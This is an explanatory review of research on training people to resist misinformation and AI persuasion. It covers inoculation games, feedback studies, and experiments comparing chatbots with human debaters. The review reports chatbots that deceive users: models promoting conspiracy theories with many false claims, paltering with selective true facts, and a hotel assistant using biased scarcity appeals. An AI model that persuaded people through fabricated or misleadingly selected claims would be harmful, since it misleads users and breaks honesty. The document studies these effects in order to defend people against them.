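Training programs are meant to build a skill that people can still use weeks later, whereas a one-paragraph warning tells them to be careful without giving them any practice. The best-known programs use inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened form of a misleading argument or tactic, along with its refutation, so that they resist the real one later.

### How inoculation works

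The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961, by analogy with vaccines. He was interested in beliefs that almost everyone in a culture shares, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth regularly. Hardly anyone disputes these beliefs, so people have no practice at defending them. A confident speaker with a few claims that brushing damages enamel might easily weaken people's belief in it.

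An inoculation begins with a threat, which here means making people realize that someone may attack their belief. They then read a weakened version of the attack and its refutation. For example, they might read that brushing wears away enamel, and then that this happens mainly when people brush too hard. According to *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), the threat gives people a reason to defend themselves and the refuted example gives them the means. Forewarning alone gives people the reason but not the means.

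*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) summarizes McGuire's work and later meta-analyses, and reports that giving people more arguments for what they already believe protects them less than inoculation does. It also cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that found "umbrella protection", in which people resist even arguments that the inoculation didn't cover. This would be useful against chatbots, which can come up with a new argument in every conversation.

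McGuire's method protects whatever belief a person holds, so it doesn't necessarily improve discernment. A cult leader could presumably use it to make followers resist good evidence.

### Teaching tactics through videos and games

Most recent inoculations teach people to recognize manipulative tactics instead of particular arguments. The facts in misleading messages change often, but tactics such as scapegoating and fake experts recur. Some programs explain these tactics in 90-second videos. Others are games in which players use the tactics themselves.

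In the online game *Bad News*, players run a fake news site and try to gain followers without losing all their credibility. They have to use six tactics: impersonation, emotional language, polarization, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. A game takes about 15 minutes. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19 that covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

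Some of these tactics are poor evidence that a message is false. An accurate report about a famine may well use emotional language, and an accurate report about a vaccine will probably quote an expert. People who learn to distrust every message with these features will reject more false messages, but more true ones as well.

### Better discernment or more suspicion?

Early studies of the games focused on ratings of false news, which players judged less reliable after playing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, re-analyzed data from five papers using signal detection methods. They measured discernment by the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 50%. They also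 measured how readily people rejected news, whether true or false.

The table shows how much each measure rose, in standardized units, from the test before the game to the test after it. The control groups played *Tetris* or no game.

| Measure | Inoculation games | Control groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Readiness to reject news, true or false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (significant) |

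The games mainly made players more suspicious than the control groups were. In signal detection terms, players seem to have lowered their criterion.

Differences between the test items can make extra suspicion look like discernment. The largest study covered 13,564 people who played *Bad News* online, and their average AUC rose from 88% to 91%. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute the rise to the choice of items, since the true ones were obviously reliable and the false ones ambiguous. People who are already sure an item is true are unlikely to change their minds about it, so greater suspicion mostly affected the false items. In another study, *Go Viral!* players were better at telling true from false a week later, but so were people who had played *Tetris*, because the headlines in the later test were easier.

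Two years later, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) re-analyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos consistently improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall.

The two analyses may not conflict much on discernment. The estimate of 0.08 in the table has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the earlier analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit that a larger one would detect. It also covered only two games and no videos. The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain this way, because the earlier analysis found a clear increase.

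The source of the data may matter more than the amount. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If the group's false headlines all had the same unrealistic giveaways, participants could learn to spot those without getting better at judging ordinary news, and more experiments of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Stafford doesn't claim to have found such a flaw, and thinks inoculation is more likely to work than before the new analysis. But an independent experiment by Hoes and colleagues in 2024 found more suspicion and no better discernment, which is a reason to take the possibility of such a flaw seriously.

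Inoculation probably improves discernment, at least for the kind of headlines its developers use. It is less clear whether it does so for the mix of messages people normally see. Other research teams could find out by testing it on news items they choose themselves.

### Adding feedback

The games may be part of the problem, because a *Bad News* player spends 15 minutes producing fake news and gets no practice at recognizing honest news. Leder and colleagues therefore added ground-truth feedback, showing people the correct answer after each decision.

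In their first experiment, everyone rated some social media posts, played *Bad News* and then rated new posts. For each new post, half of the participants also named the tactic they thought it used, if any, and were then told whether the post was real and whether they had rated it correctly. A week later, everyone rated the original posts again. People who had received feedback were better at identifying both false and real posts than people who had only played the game. The feedback was about different posts, so they had learned something more general than which posts were real. Feedback also helped in a second laboratory experiment. The two experiments had 512 participants in total.

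Surveys of 4,418 people playing *Bad News* or a similar game online gave comparable results. Feedback helped these players mainly by making them better at recognizing real news, a skill the games had seemed to harm. This evidence is weaker because the researchers couldn't assign players at random and instead compared people who played at different times. In the laboratory, the feedback group also had extra practice at naming tactics, which may explain some of its advantage.

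Feedback also helped the Czech readers who were learning to recognize AI-written text, but it did little for employees who clicked on fake phishing emails. Those employees got feedback only after a mistake, and most barely looked at it. Leder and colleagues' participants also learned when they had answered correctly, including when they had been right to trust something.

### How quickly protection fades

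In a 2021 experiment by Maertens and colleagues, people who had played *Bad News* still rated false headlines as less reliable 13 weeks later. They had also rated headlines right after the game and again after one and five weeks. In a second experiment, people were tested only on the day of the game and nine weeks later, by which time the effect had become negligible. The repeated tests in the first experiment had apparently worked as booster sessions.

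These experiments provide little evidence about how long discernment lasts, because Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found no improvement in it at any point in either experiment. Players did become more suspicious, and that effect lasted with repeated tests but faded without them. The re-analysis included only 58 players from the first experiment and 54 from the second, so it could have missed a small gain in discernment.

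More recent work also treats fading mainly as a problem of memory. Leder and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Maertens and colleagues and by Capewell and colleagues, which found that protection may fade quickly unless people do an exercise that strengthens their memory of the lesson. Rating a few headlines afterwards can be enough. This kind of booster is easy to give, but it presumably strengthens whatever people learned, including a habit of doubting everything. Boosters with feedback on both true and false items seem more promising. The improvement Leder and colleagues found after one week is encouraging, but election campaigns last much longer.

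### Recognizing falsehoods written by AI

Games like *Bad News* teach people to recognize tactics such as trolling and fearmongering, but these may not be the tactics that matter most when AI is the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots became more persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, and a person trained by these games might see nothing wrong with a list of statistics.

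*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) based its training on a much broader set of tactics. The researchers used a language model to help classify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and sorted the strategies into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims.

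They then tested a short briefing on 749 American adults. Participants learned about the 13 groups, practiced identifying them in three claims, with feedback, and read a reminder that a claim isn't false just because it uses a persuasion strategy. Each participant rated 7 true claims and 13 false ones on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims.

The briefing widened the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but this difference was not statistically significant. The chance of rating a true claim above a false one (the AUC) rose from 76% to 80%, which was barely significant. The benefit was concentrated in claims about unfamiliar topics, where the gap widened by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 points for familiar topics.

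Belief in true claims stayed almost exactly the same, so the briefing didn't make people more cynical. The reminder may not be the reason, because people briefed on the strategies without it believed true claims just as much. The reminder made more difference when Guo and colleagues gave the briefings to language models. Without the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated true claims as less believable than it had with no briefing.

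It is unclear how much people used what they had learned. When they explained their ratings of false claims, briefed participants mentioned one of the strategies 4.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for those who weren't briefed. Briefed participants rated the claims right after the briefing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

### Playing the part of a language model

It is easier to practice for reading a false claim than for talking with a chatbot designed to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether people resist AI persuaders better if they know how language models are trained. In their 15-minute tutorial, LLMimic, people play the role of a model in training and watch their score change as they answer.

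The tutorial takes players through three stages of model training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, so players choose likely continuations. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate sample answers, and players do the same. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to give answers people prefer, and players choose the better of two acceptable replies. Along the way, players produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

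The experiment had a 2 × 3 design, meaning that each participant got one of two lessons and then one of three persuasion scenarios, both chosen at random. The final sample was 274 American adults, of whom 141 played LLMimic and 133 watched a video about the history of AI. They then dealt with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that did one of the following:

- asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children
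- tried to get money out of them by any means, for no particular cause
- helped them book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured"

| Scenario | Persuaded after the history video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Malicious request for money | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel booking | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Overall, the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after LLMimic than in the video group, which only just reached statistical significance (p = .045). But the share of people persuaded was only about a fifth lower, a gap of 11 percentage points. By chance, the video group had more people in the charity scenario, where persuasion succeeded most often. With the same mix of scenarios in both groups, the gap would have been about 9 points. The effect was not significant in any of the three scenarios on its own.

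LLMimic reduced donations to a real charity about as much as payments to a swindler. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to make people resist persuasion in general, whether it is legitimate or manipulative. They also see some signs that the tutorial helped people tell the two apart. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played LLMimic gave more to the charity than the video group ($72 against $63) and less to the swindler ($43 against $61). But only 11 people in each group paid the swindler, and the money was imaginary.

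They also point out that LLMimic players rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and socially responsible. But for "truthfulness", participants actually said whether they had enough information to make an informed decision, and for "social responsibility" they gave their general attitude to AI persuasion.

The hotel scenario is also hard to interpret. Although it was labeled "ethical," Fan and colleagues found that its chatbot used biased information and appeals to scarcity more often than the malicious one did. Someone who ignored its featured hotels may have been showing good judgment.

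It is also unclear why LLMimic worked. Players reported knowing more about AI than people who had watched the video, but this knowledge didn't predict whether the chatbot persuaded them. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them. The tutorial's examples of persuasion may have mattered more than its account of how models learn. An experiment could test this by teaching the two separately.

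### Lessons about voice assistants

Voice assistants such as Alexa may be persuasive partly because they sound human. In *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions*, Markus, Baumann and Pfister (2025) developed two online lessons to help users resist this influence. The first explains why people treat machines as social beings and what risks follow. The second teaches users to recognize design features that can persuade, and suggests ways to cope with them. Thirty-six students took the first lesson and 34 took the second, and both groups answered the same questions before and after.

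After the lessons, both groups agreed more strongly that voice assistants aim to influence opinions and sell products, and both trusted the assistants less. Students who had the lesson on coping also felt better able to notice when an assistant was influencing them, but neither group felt better able to prevent it. Among students who had the lesson on why machines seem human, confidence in their ability to prevent it fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

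Lower confidence may be a good result if people were overconfident to begin with. But the study had no control group, and it measured only what students said about themselves, not whether they resisted an actual attempt at persuasion. Agreeing that voice assistants are out to sell things could reflect greater suspicion as much as greater knowledge.

Komissarov argues that lessons like these must give people real experience of AI's failures, because being fooled by an invented fact teaches them more than hearing that chatbots invent facts. This applies McGuire's idea of a weakened dose to AI itself. The hypothesis is reasonable, but so far only informal observations from Komissarov's own courses support it.

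### Does training work outside studies?

According to Komissarov, researchers tried to inoculate the public in 2022 by showing 90-second videos about manipulative tactics in YouTube ad slots. The videos reached about 5.4 million users at roughly $0.05 per view. Viewers were better at identifying manipulative content in later tests, which shows that such videos can teach people who didn't volunteer for a study. But people who can identify a tactic in a test question may still be swayed by it, as the investors in Rahman and colleagues' study were.

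*Bad News* has been played more than a million times, and the UK Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization and the United Nations backed *Go Viral!*. The surveys inside these games covered people who had chosen both to play and to answer questions, so the respondents may have been unusually keen to learn.

The best evidence on whether training works in everyday life still comes from workplace phishing training, where large randomized trials found little or no benefit. A comparable trial for AI persuasion would train a random half of a large group, then test everyone weeks later with both honest and misleading chatbots. Researchers have not run even a follow-up test of LLMimic or the voice-assistant lessons.

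## Judging claims and arguing back in conversation

Even without training, people can question what a chatbot tells them by raising an objection, asking for the other side, or looking up a claim that sounds wrong. This defense tests the content of a message instead of its source, so it could improve discernment, because a sound argument should withstand objections better than a misleading one. But it takes time and some knowledge of the topic, which people talking to an AI often lack.

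### AI against champion debaters

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments that included 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people discussed a British policy by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

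The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to elite debaters. One group had done best in a tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policies for the experiment, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to persuade by providing information.

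| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In the experiment on donations to Save the Children, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, a third of the AI's increase, although their firm had collected for the charity for seven years.

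To try to close the gap, the researchers then brought back 43 of the debaters for about eight hours of coaching. The debaters practiced against the AI, saw how persuasive each of their earlier conversations had been, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length worked better. An average AI reply was 294 words long and arrived in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With these limits, the AI lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

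### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead in persuasiveness to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasiveness. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human or AI made no significant difference. People also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted AI for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned from it. The gap was only about half as large for how enjoyable and understanding it was.

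Earlier research found similar results. In the 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling the AI to supply facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use stories or appeal to people's moral values. With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4 made more arguments than human persuaders and wrote four times as many sentences.

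Claim density can't be the whole explanation. Restricting the AI changed its speed, the length of its messages and the number of its claims together, so any of the three might be responsible. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a rise of 54%, which implies that they made fewer than five. Yet they were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better, or something else in their messages made up the difference.

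In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told a chatbot arguing against conspiracy theories to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. This roughly halved their length, with no detectable loss of effect. But only 137 people got the short replies, and the study was just large enough to detect a 50% drop in the effect, so it could easily have missed a 25% drop. Replacing the conversation with a single tailored message made no substantial difference either. The chatbot lost most of its effect without evidence, but it is less clear that adding more evidence always makes it more persuasive.

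Researchers also don't know why additional claims help persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a particular person finds convincing, or that people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The explanation matters for defense because people could learn not to be impressed by long lists, but that wouldn't protect them against the one claim that answers their own doubt.

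### Less time to object

Long, fast replies may also persuade because, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, they give people less opportunity to evaluate the claims and argue against them. The AI writes about 1,900 words in an average conversation, and 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds. If this were the reason for AI's lead, its effect would probably fade faster than a human persuader's, because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner.

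In September 2026, 2,782 people rated the policies again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Of the AI's original 12.9-point effect, 1.9 points remained (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14%. Of the human persuaders' 7.3-point effect, 0.4 points remained, or about 5%, which is indistinguishable from zero. These percentages are imprecise, but they give no sign that people had thought less about what the AI told them.

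Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, since each could renew it, but the researchers leave that question to future work.

### Recognizing false claims

Thinking about a chatbot's claims helps people only if they can tell which ones are wrong. After each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). People's feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

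Software did the fact-checking, and its mistakes could hide part of the relationship. But in the 2025 experiments, ratings from software doing the same job correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, so a strong relationship would probably have shown up. Some people may also have noticed errors without thinking of them as lies, but that wouldn't explain why inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changes of mind as accurate ones. People don't seem to have given the inaccurate claims any less weight.

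If listeners don't penalize false claims, a persuader has little reason to avoid them. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate overall. But changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
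| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models: sending the reply that software predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models: training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time with this instruction and 78% of the time with others. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, with 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across everything they tested was 9.4 points, with 16% of claims inaccurate.

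The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims, so a false claim seems to persuade about as much as any other claim.

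### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In those experiments, either side of a political question could be reasonable. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested claims that were nearly all false. In four experiments, 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for or against it.

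| Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

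When GPT-4o was not instructed to be accurate, it raised belief in a theory about as well as it lowered it. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments of the chatbot that misled them into believing the theory as stronger than those of the chatbot that argued against it (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5), and they thought the two about equally unbiased. People had picked theories they found partly believable, so they may have enjoyed hearing that there was some truth in them.

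Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left its effectiveness at arguing against them almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the chatbot didn't argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them, a practice called paltering, so a participant who checked every sentence might have found nothing wrong.

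When instructed to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. The other newer models in the table complied in at least 88% of theirs. People's protection therefore depended heavily on which company's model they got.

Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, participants who had talked to the misleading chatbot learned that it had deceived them, and a second chatbot corrected its false claims. Their belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In a later experiment, one participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% during the conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction.

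These conditions were close to ideal because the correction came within minutes, answered the exact claims and included an admission of deceit. Outside a study, people may never receive a correction. Corrections also don't seem to teach people to judge claims themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in misinformation but built no lasting discernment skills, so people who rely on an AI to correct them still depend on the AI being right.

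### Checking claims

Checking 37 claims at a minute each would take more than twice as long as the conversation, so people are unlikely to do it. But checking a few might be enough, and the shares of false claims that Costello and colleagues report give a rough idea of how well this would work.

Even a brief check of a chatbot's claims could help people tell when it is misleading them. With standard GPT-4o, 22.8% of claims were false when it promoted a conspiracy theory and 4.5% when it argued against one. Suppose someone picks three claims at random and always finds out correctly whether they are true. The chance of finding at least one false claim is 54% (1 − 0.772³) when the chatbot promotes a conspiracy theory and 13% when it argues against one. If people rejected everything a chatbot said after finding a false claim, they would reject the one promoting a conspiracy theory about four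 times as often as the one arguing against it.

When GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate, 5.9% and 4.0% of its claims were false, and the chances of catching a false one were 17% and 12%, so checking hardly distinguishes the two. To catch a chatbot that misleads with true facts, people have to ask what it left out, because looking up its claims won't show them that.

People also have to decide to check. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested what encourages them to. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each sent it a question from a list and got a false answer, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. Participants who got the answer in a conversational style found it more credible than those who got a plainer version. The conversational style also made people less likely to think of the assistant as a machine that lacks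 judgment and can't sense emotion.

Some participants could also verify the answer. McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), an article from Sundar's university, reports that participants saw either a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button they had to click before continuing, an optional button, or none of these. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button.

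Nearly half of the people with the optional button used it, which is encouraging. Some of them probably doubted the answer already, so their lower trust isn't all due to the check. The compulsory button avoids this problem. But every answer in the experiment was false, so we can't tell whether people who checked a true answer would have kept trusting it. Real chatbots will also need a reliable check, which is harder to provide than a button in an experiment where the researchers know the answer.

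Asking a chatbot to defend its claims is a poor way to check them. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case by challenging them. The harder they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. MIT Sloan recommends validating AI output outside the chat.

### Why people argue less with AI

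People who think they are talking to a machine may not argue much. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were chatting with another participant and others with an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view.

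People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less and used fewer words like "but" and "however". They also gave fewer reasons for their own view and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many described its opinions as hard-coded or not really opinions. Tomaino argues that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they don't bother to argue with a partner they think they can't persuade. Because they don't argue, they think of fewer reasons for their own position, which makes them easier to persuade.

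Three further results fit this explanation. Tomaino reports that when people learned that the AI could be persuaded, they argued with it more and its advantage shrank. The same happened when the researchers gave people the goal of persuading their partner. When people got a message they couldn't answer, it was equally persuasive whether they thought a human or an AI had sent it.

Research on labels in conversation conflicts with this, finding either little difference or more persuasion by a partner labeled human. The topic may matter, since people may have little to lose by changing their minds about when to exercise but may argue with anyone about abortion. The belief that AI can't be persuaded is also unlikely to explain much of AI's lead over the debaters, because nobody told people in those experiments whether their partner was an AI or a human, although the speed of the replies may have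 given it away.

Warning people that a chatbot can change their minds would be easy and might make them harder to manipulate, but it wouldn't necessarily make them better judges. People who argue back come up with reasons for the view they already hold, so arguing may protect a mistaken belief from a truthful chatbot just as well as a correct belief from a misleading one. Such a warning may have the same drawback.

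### People are not simply gullible

People don't believe everything a chatbot tells them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, but about half of the people who opposed a policy before the AI argued for it still didn't support it afterwards. The AI's lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points at the 75th percentile of knowledge, compared with 7.0 at the 25th).

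People also respond somewhat to the quality of a case. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded in 82% of first trials when they argued for the truth and in 60% when they argued for something false. If the rest count as rejections, d′ is about 0.7, though some of that comes from what people already knew. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did better, with a d′ of about 1.3, and Claude's influence on them declined over successive questions.

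Costello and colleagues also found signs that people were using judgment, although average belief changed by similar amounts in both directions. In their first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. When the chatbot promoted a theory, it mostly persuaded people that the theory might contain some truth.

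People were even more careful about what they shared. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion of people who said they would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though both models had changed people's private beliefs by more than 20 points. Sharing something false can damage a person's reputation, which gives people a reason to hold back that they don't have when they answer a survey. However, participants only said what they would do, and nobody actually posted anything.

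Convictions seem especially hard to change. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people tended to stay close to their initial convictions even after repeated exposure to AI's arguments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that it is hard to get people's attention outside paid experiments and harder still to change a view they already hold.

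The two sets of findings are compatible if people judge the reasoning but take the facts on trust. A chatbot that gives no evidence persuades people much less, so they evidently want reasons. But they can't tell an invented statistic from a real one just by reading it, and they seldom stop to check during a conversation. In ordinary life, taking facts on trust is often sensible, because most people who quote a figure haven't made it up.

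If that is right, people who like to think things through won't necessarily be safer. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* found that the people who were most persuaded by AI trusted it more and were more agreeable and extraverted, but they also had a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard. These are only correlations, but the one with need for cognition would make sense if AI persuades mainly by giving people a lot of evidence to think about, some of it false.

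## Learning from repeated dealings with an AI

Someone who trusts a chatbot's facts may stop doing so after it has misled them a few times, as people do with an unreliable mechanic. This works even if they never recognize a persuasion tactic, but they have to find out that they were misled. The most direct evidence on whether experience builds a defense comes from a few recent experiments that followed the same people through a series of conversations with an AI.

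### An advantage that shrinks

Liu and colleagues gave each quiz taker the same persuader for all ten questions, who argued at random for the right or wrong answer. In their first study of 1,242 participants, the persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who could win a £10 bonus for being persuasive. Quiz takers knew that the persuader's input "may or may not be helpful".

On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed the human persuaders. This lead shrank by about a point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. In a follow-up study, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, although it was compared with the human persuaders from the first study.

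People went along with both AIs less often as the questions progressed, mainly when the AIs argued for wrong answers. The table shows the change per question, in percentage points, in how often people went along with the persuader.

| Persuader | Arguing for the wrong answer | Arguing for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.58 | −0.45 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek v3 | −1.29 | −0.43 (not significant) |
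| Humans | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.24 (not significant) |

Some of this apparent discernment may be general suspicion. Taken at face value, Claude's two slopes imply that people rejected about 47% of its deceptive arguments at the start and 61% at the end, while their rejection of its truthful arguments rose from about 9% to 13%. That raises d′, a measure of discernment, only from about 1.25 to 1.4, and more than half of the extra protection comes from a lower criterion, meaning a greater readiness to reject any argument. But people may not have become warier of the truthful arguments, in which case all of the extra protection comes from better discernment.

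Quiz takers seem to have become harder for an AI to persuade after catching it in an error, meaning that they stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. After such an experience, compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% with Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% with DeepSeek. With human persuaders, it barely changed (60.0% to 59.1%). People who catch an error probably know more than others and would be harder to persuade anyway, but that should have lowered compliance with human persuaders too.

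It isn't clear why the AIs lost influence when the human persuaders didn't. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than people did, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this confidence backfires when someone knows the claim is false. Quiz takers may also have tired of the AI's repetitive phrasing, although that would presumably have hurt its truthful arguments just as much. Believing that the partner was an AI doesn't seem to be the reason, because about half of the people with a human partner thought they were talking to an AI, and they didn't grow more resistant to wrong answers.

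All these analyses of change over time were exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't committed to them in advance. Exploratory results are more likely to be flukes, but the similar pattern with DeepSeek makes a fluke less likely here.

The quiz takers weren't told the right answers until the quiz was over, so they had to catch errors using what they already knew. This was fairly easy, because people who took the quiz alone got 70% right, and some questions paired the real answer with an invented one, such as "Oiticica" for the longest river in South America.

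### With and without the right answers

The four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used harder questions and tested whether people need to see the right answers. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. In the first two experiments they got 49% right, which is no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and answered those five again.

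The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one argued for each half the time. In the fifth conversation, every adviser argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how often people switched.

The first two experiments, with 251 students in total, tested each student on a question they felt unsure about. The third, with 420 students, used a question each student had answered correctly and felt very sure about (95% on average). The table shows how many students switched answers after talking to the AI.

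| Test question | Saw the right answer after each conversation? | Switched after a helpful record | Switched after a mixed record | Switched after an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right all four times. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The third experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned feedback at random instead of comparing two experiments run at different times.

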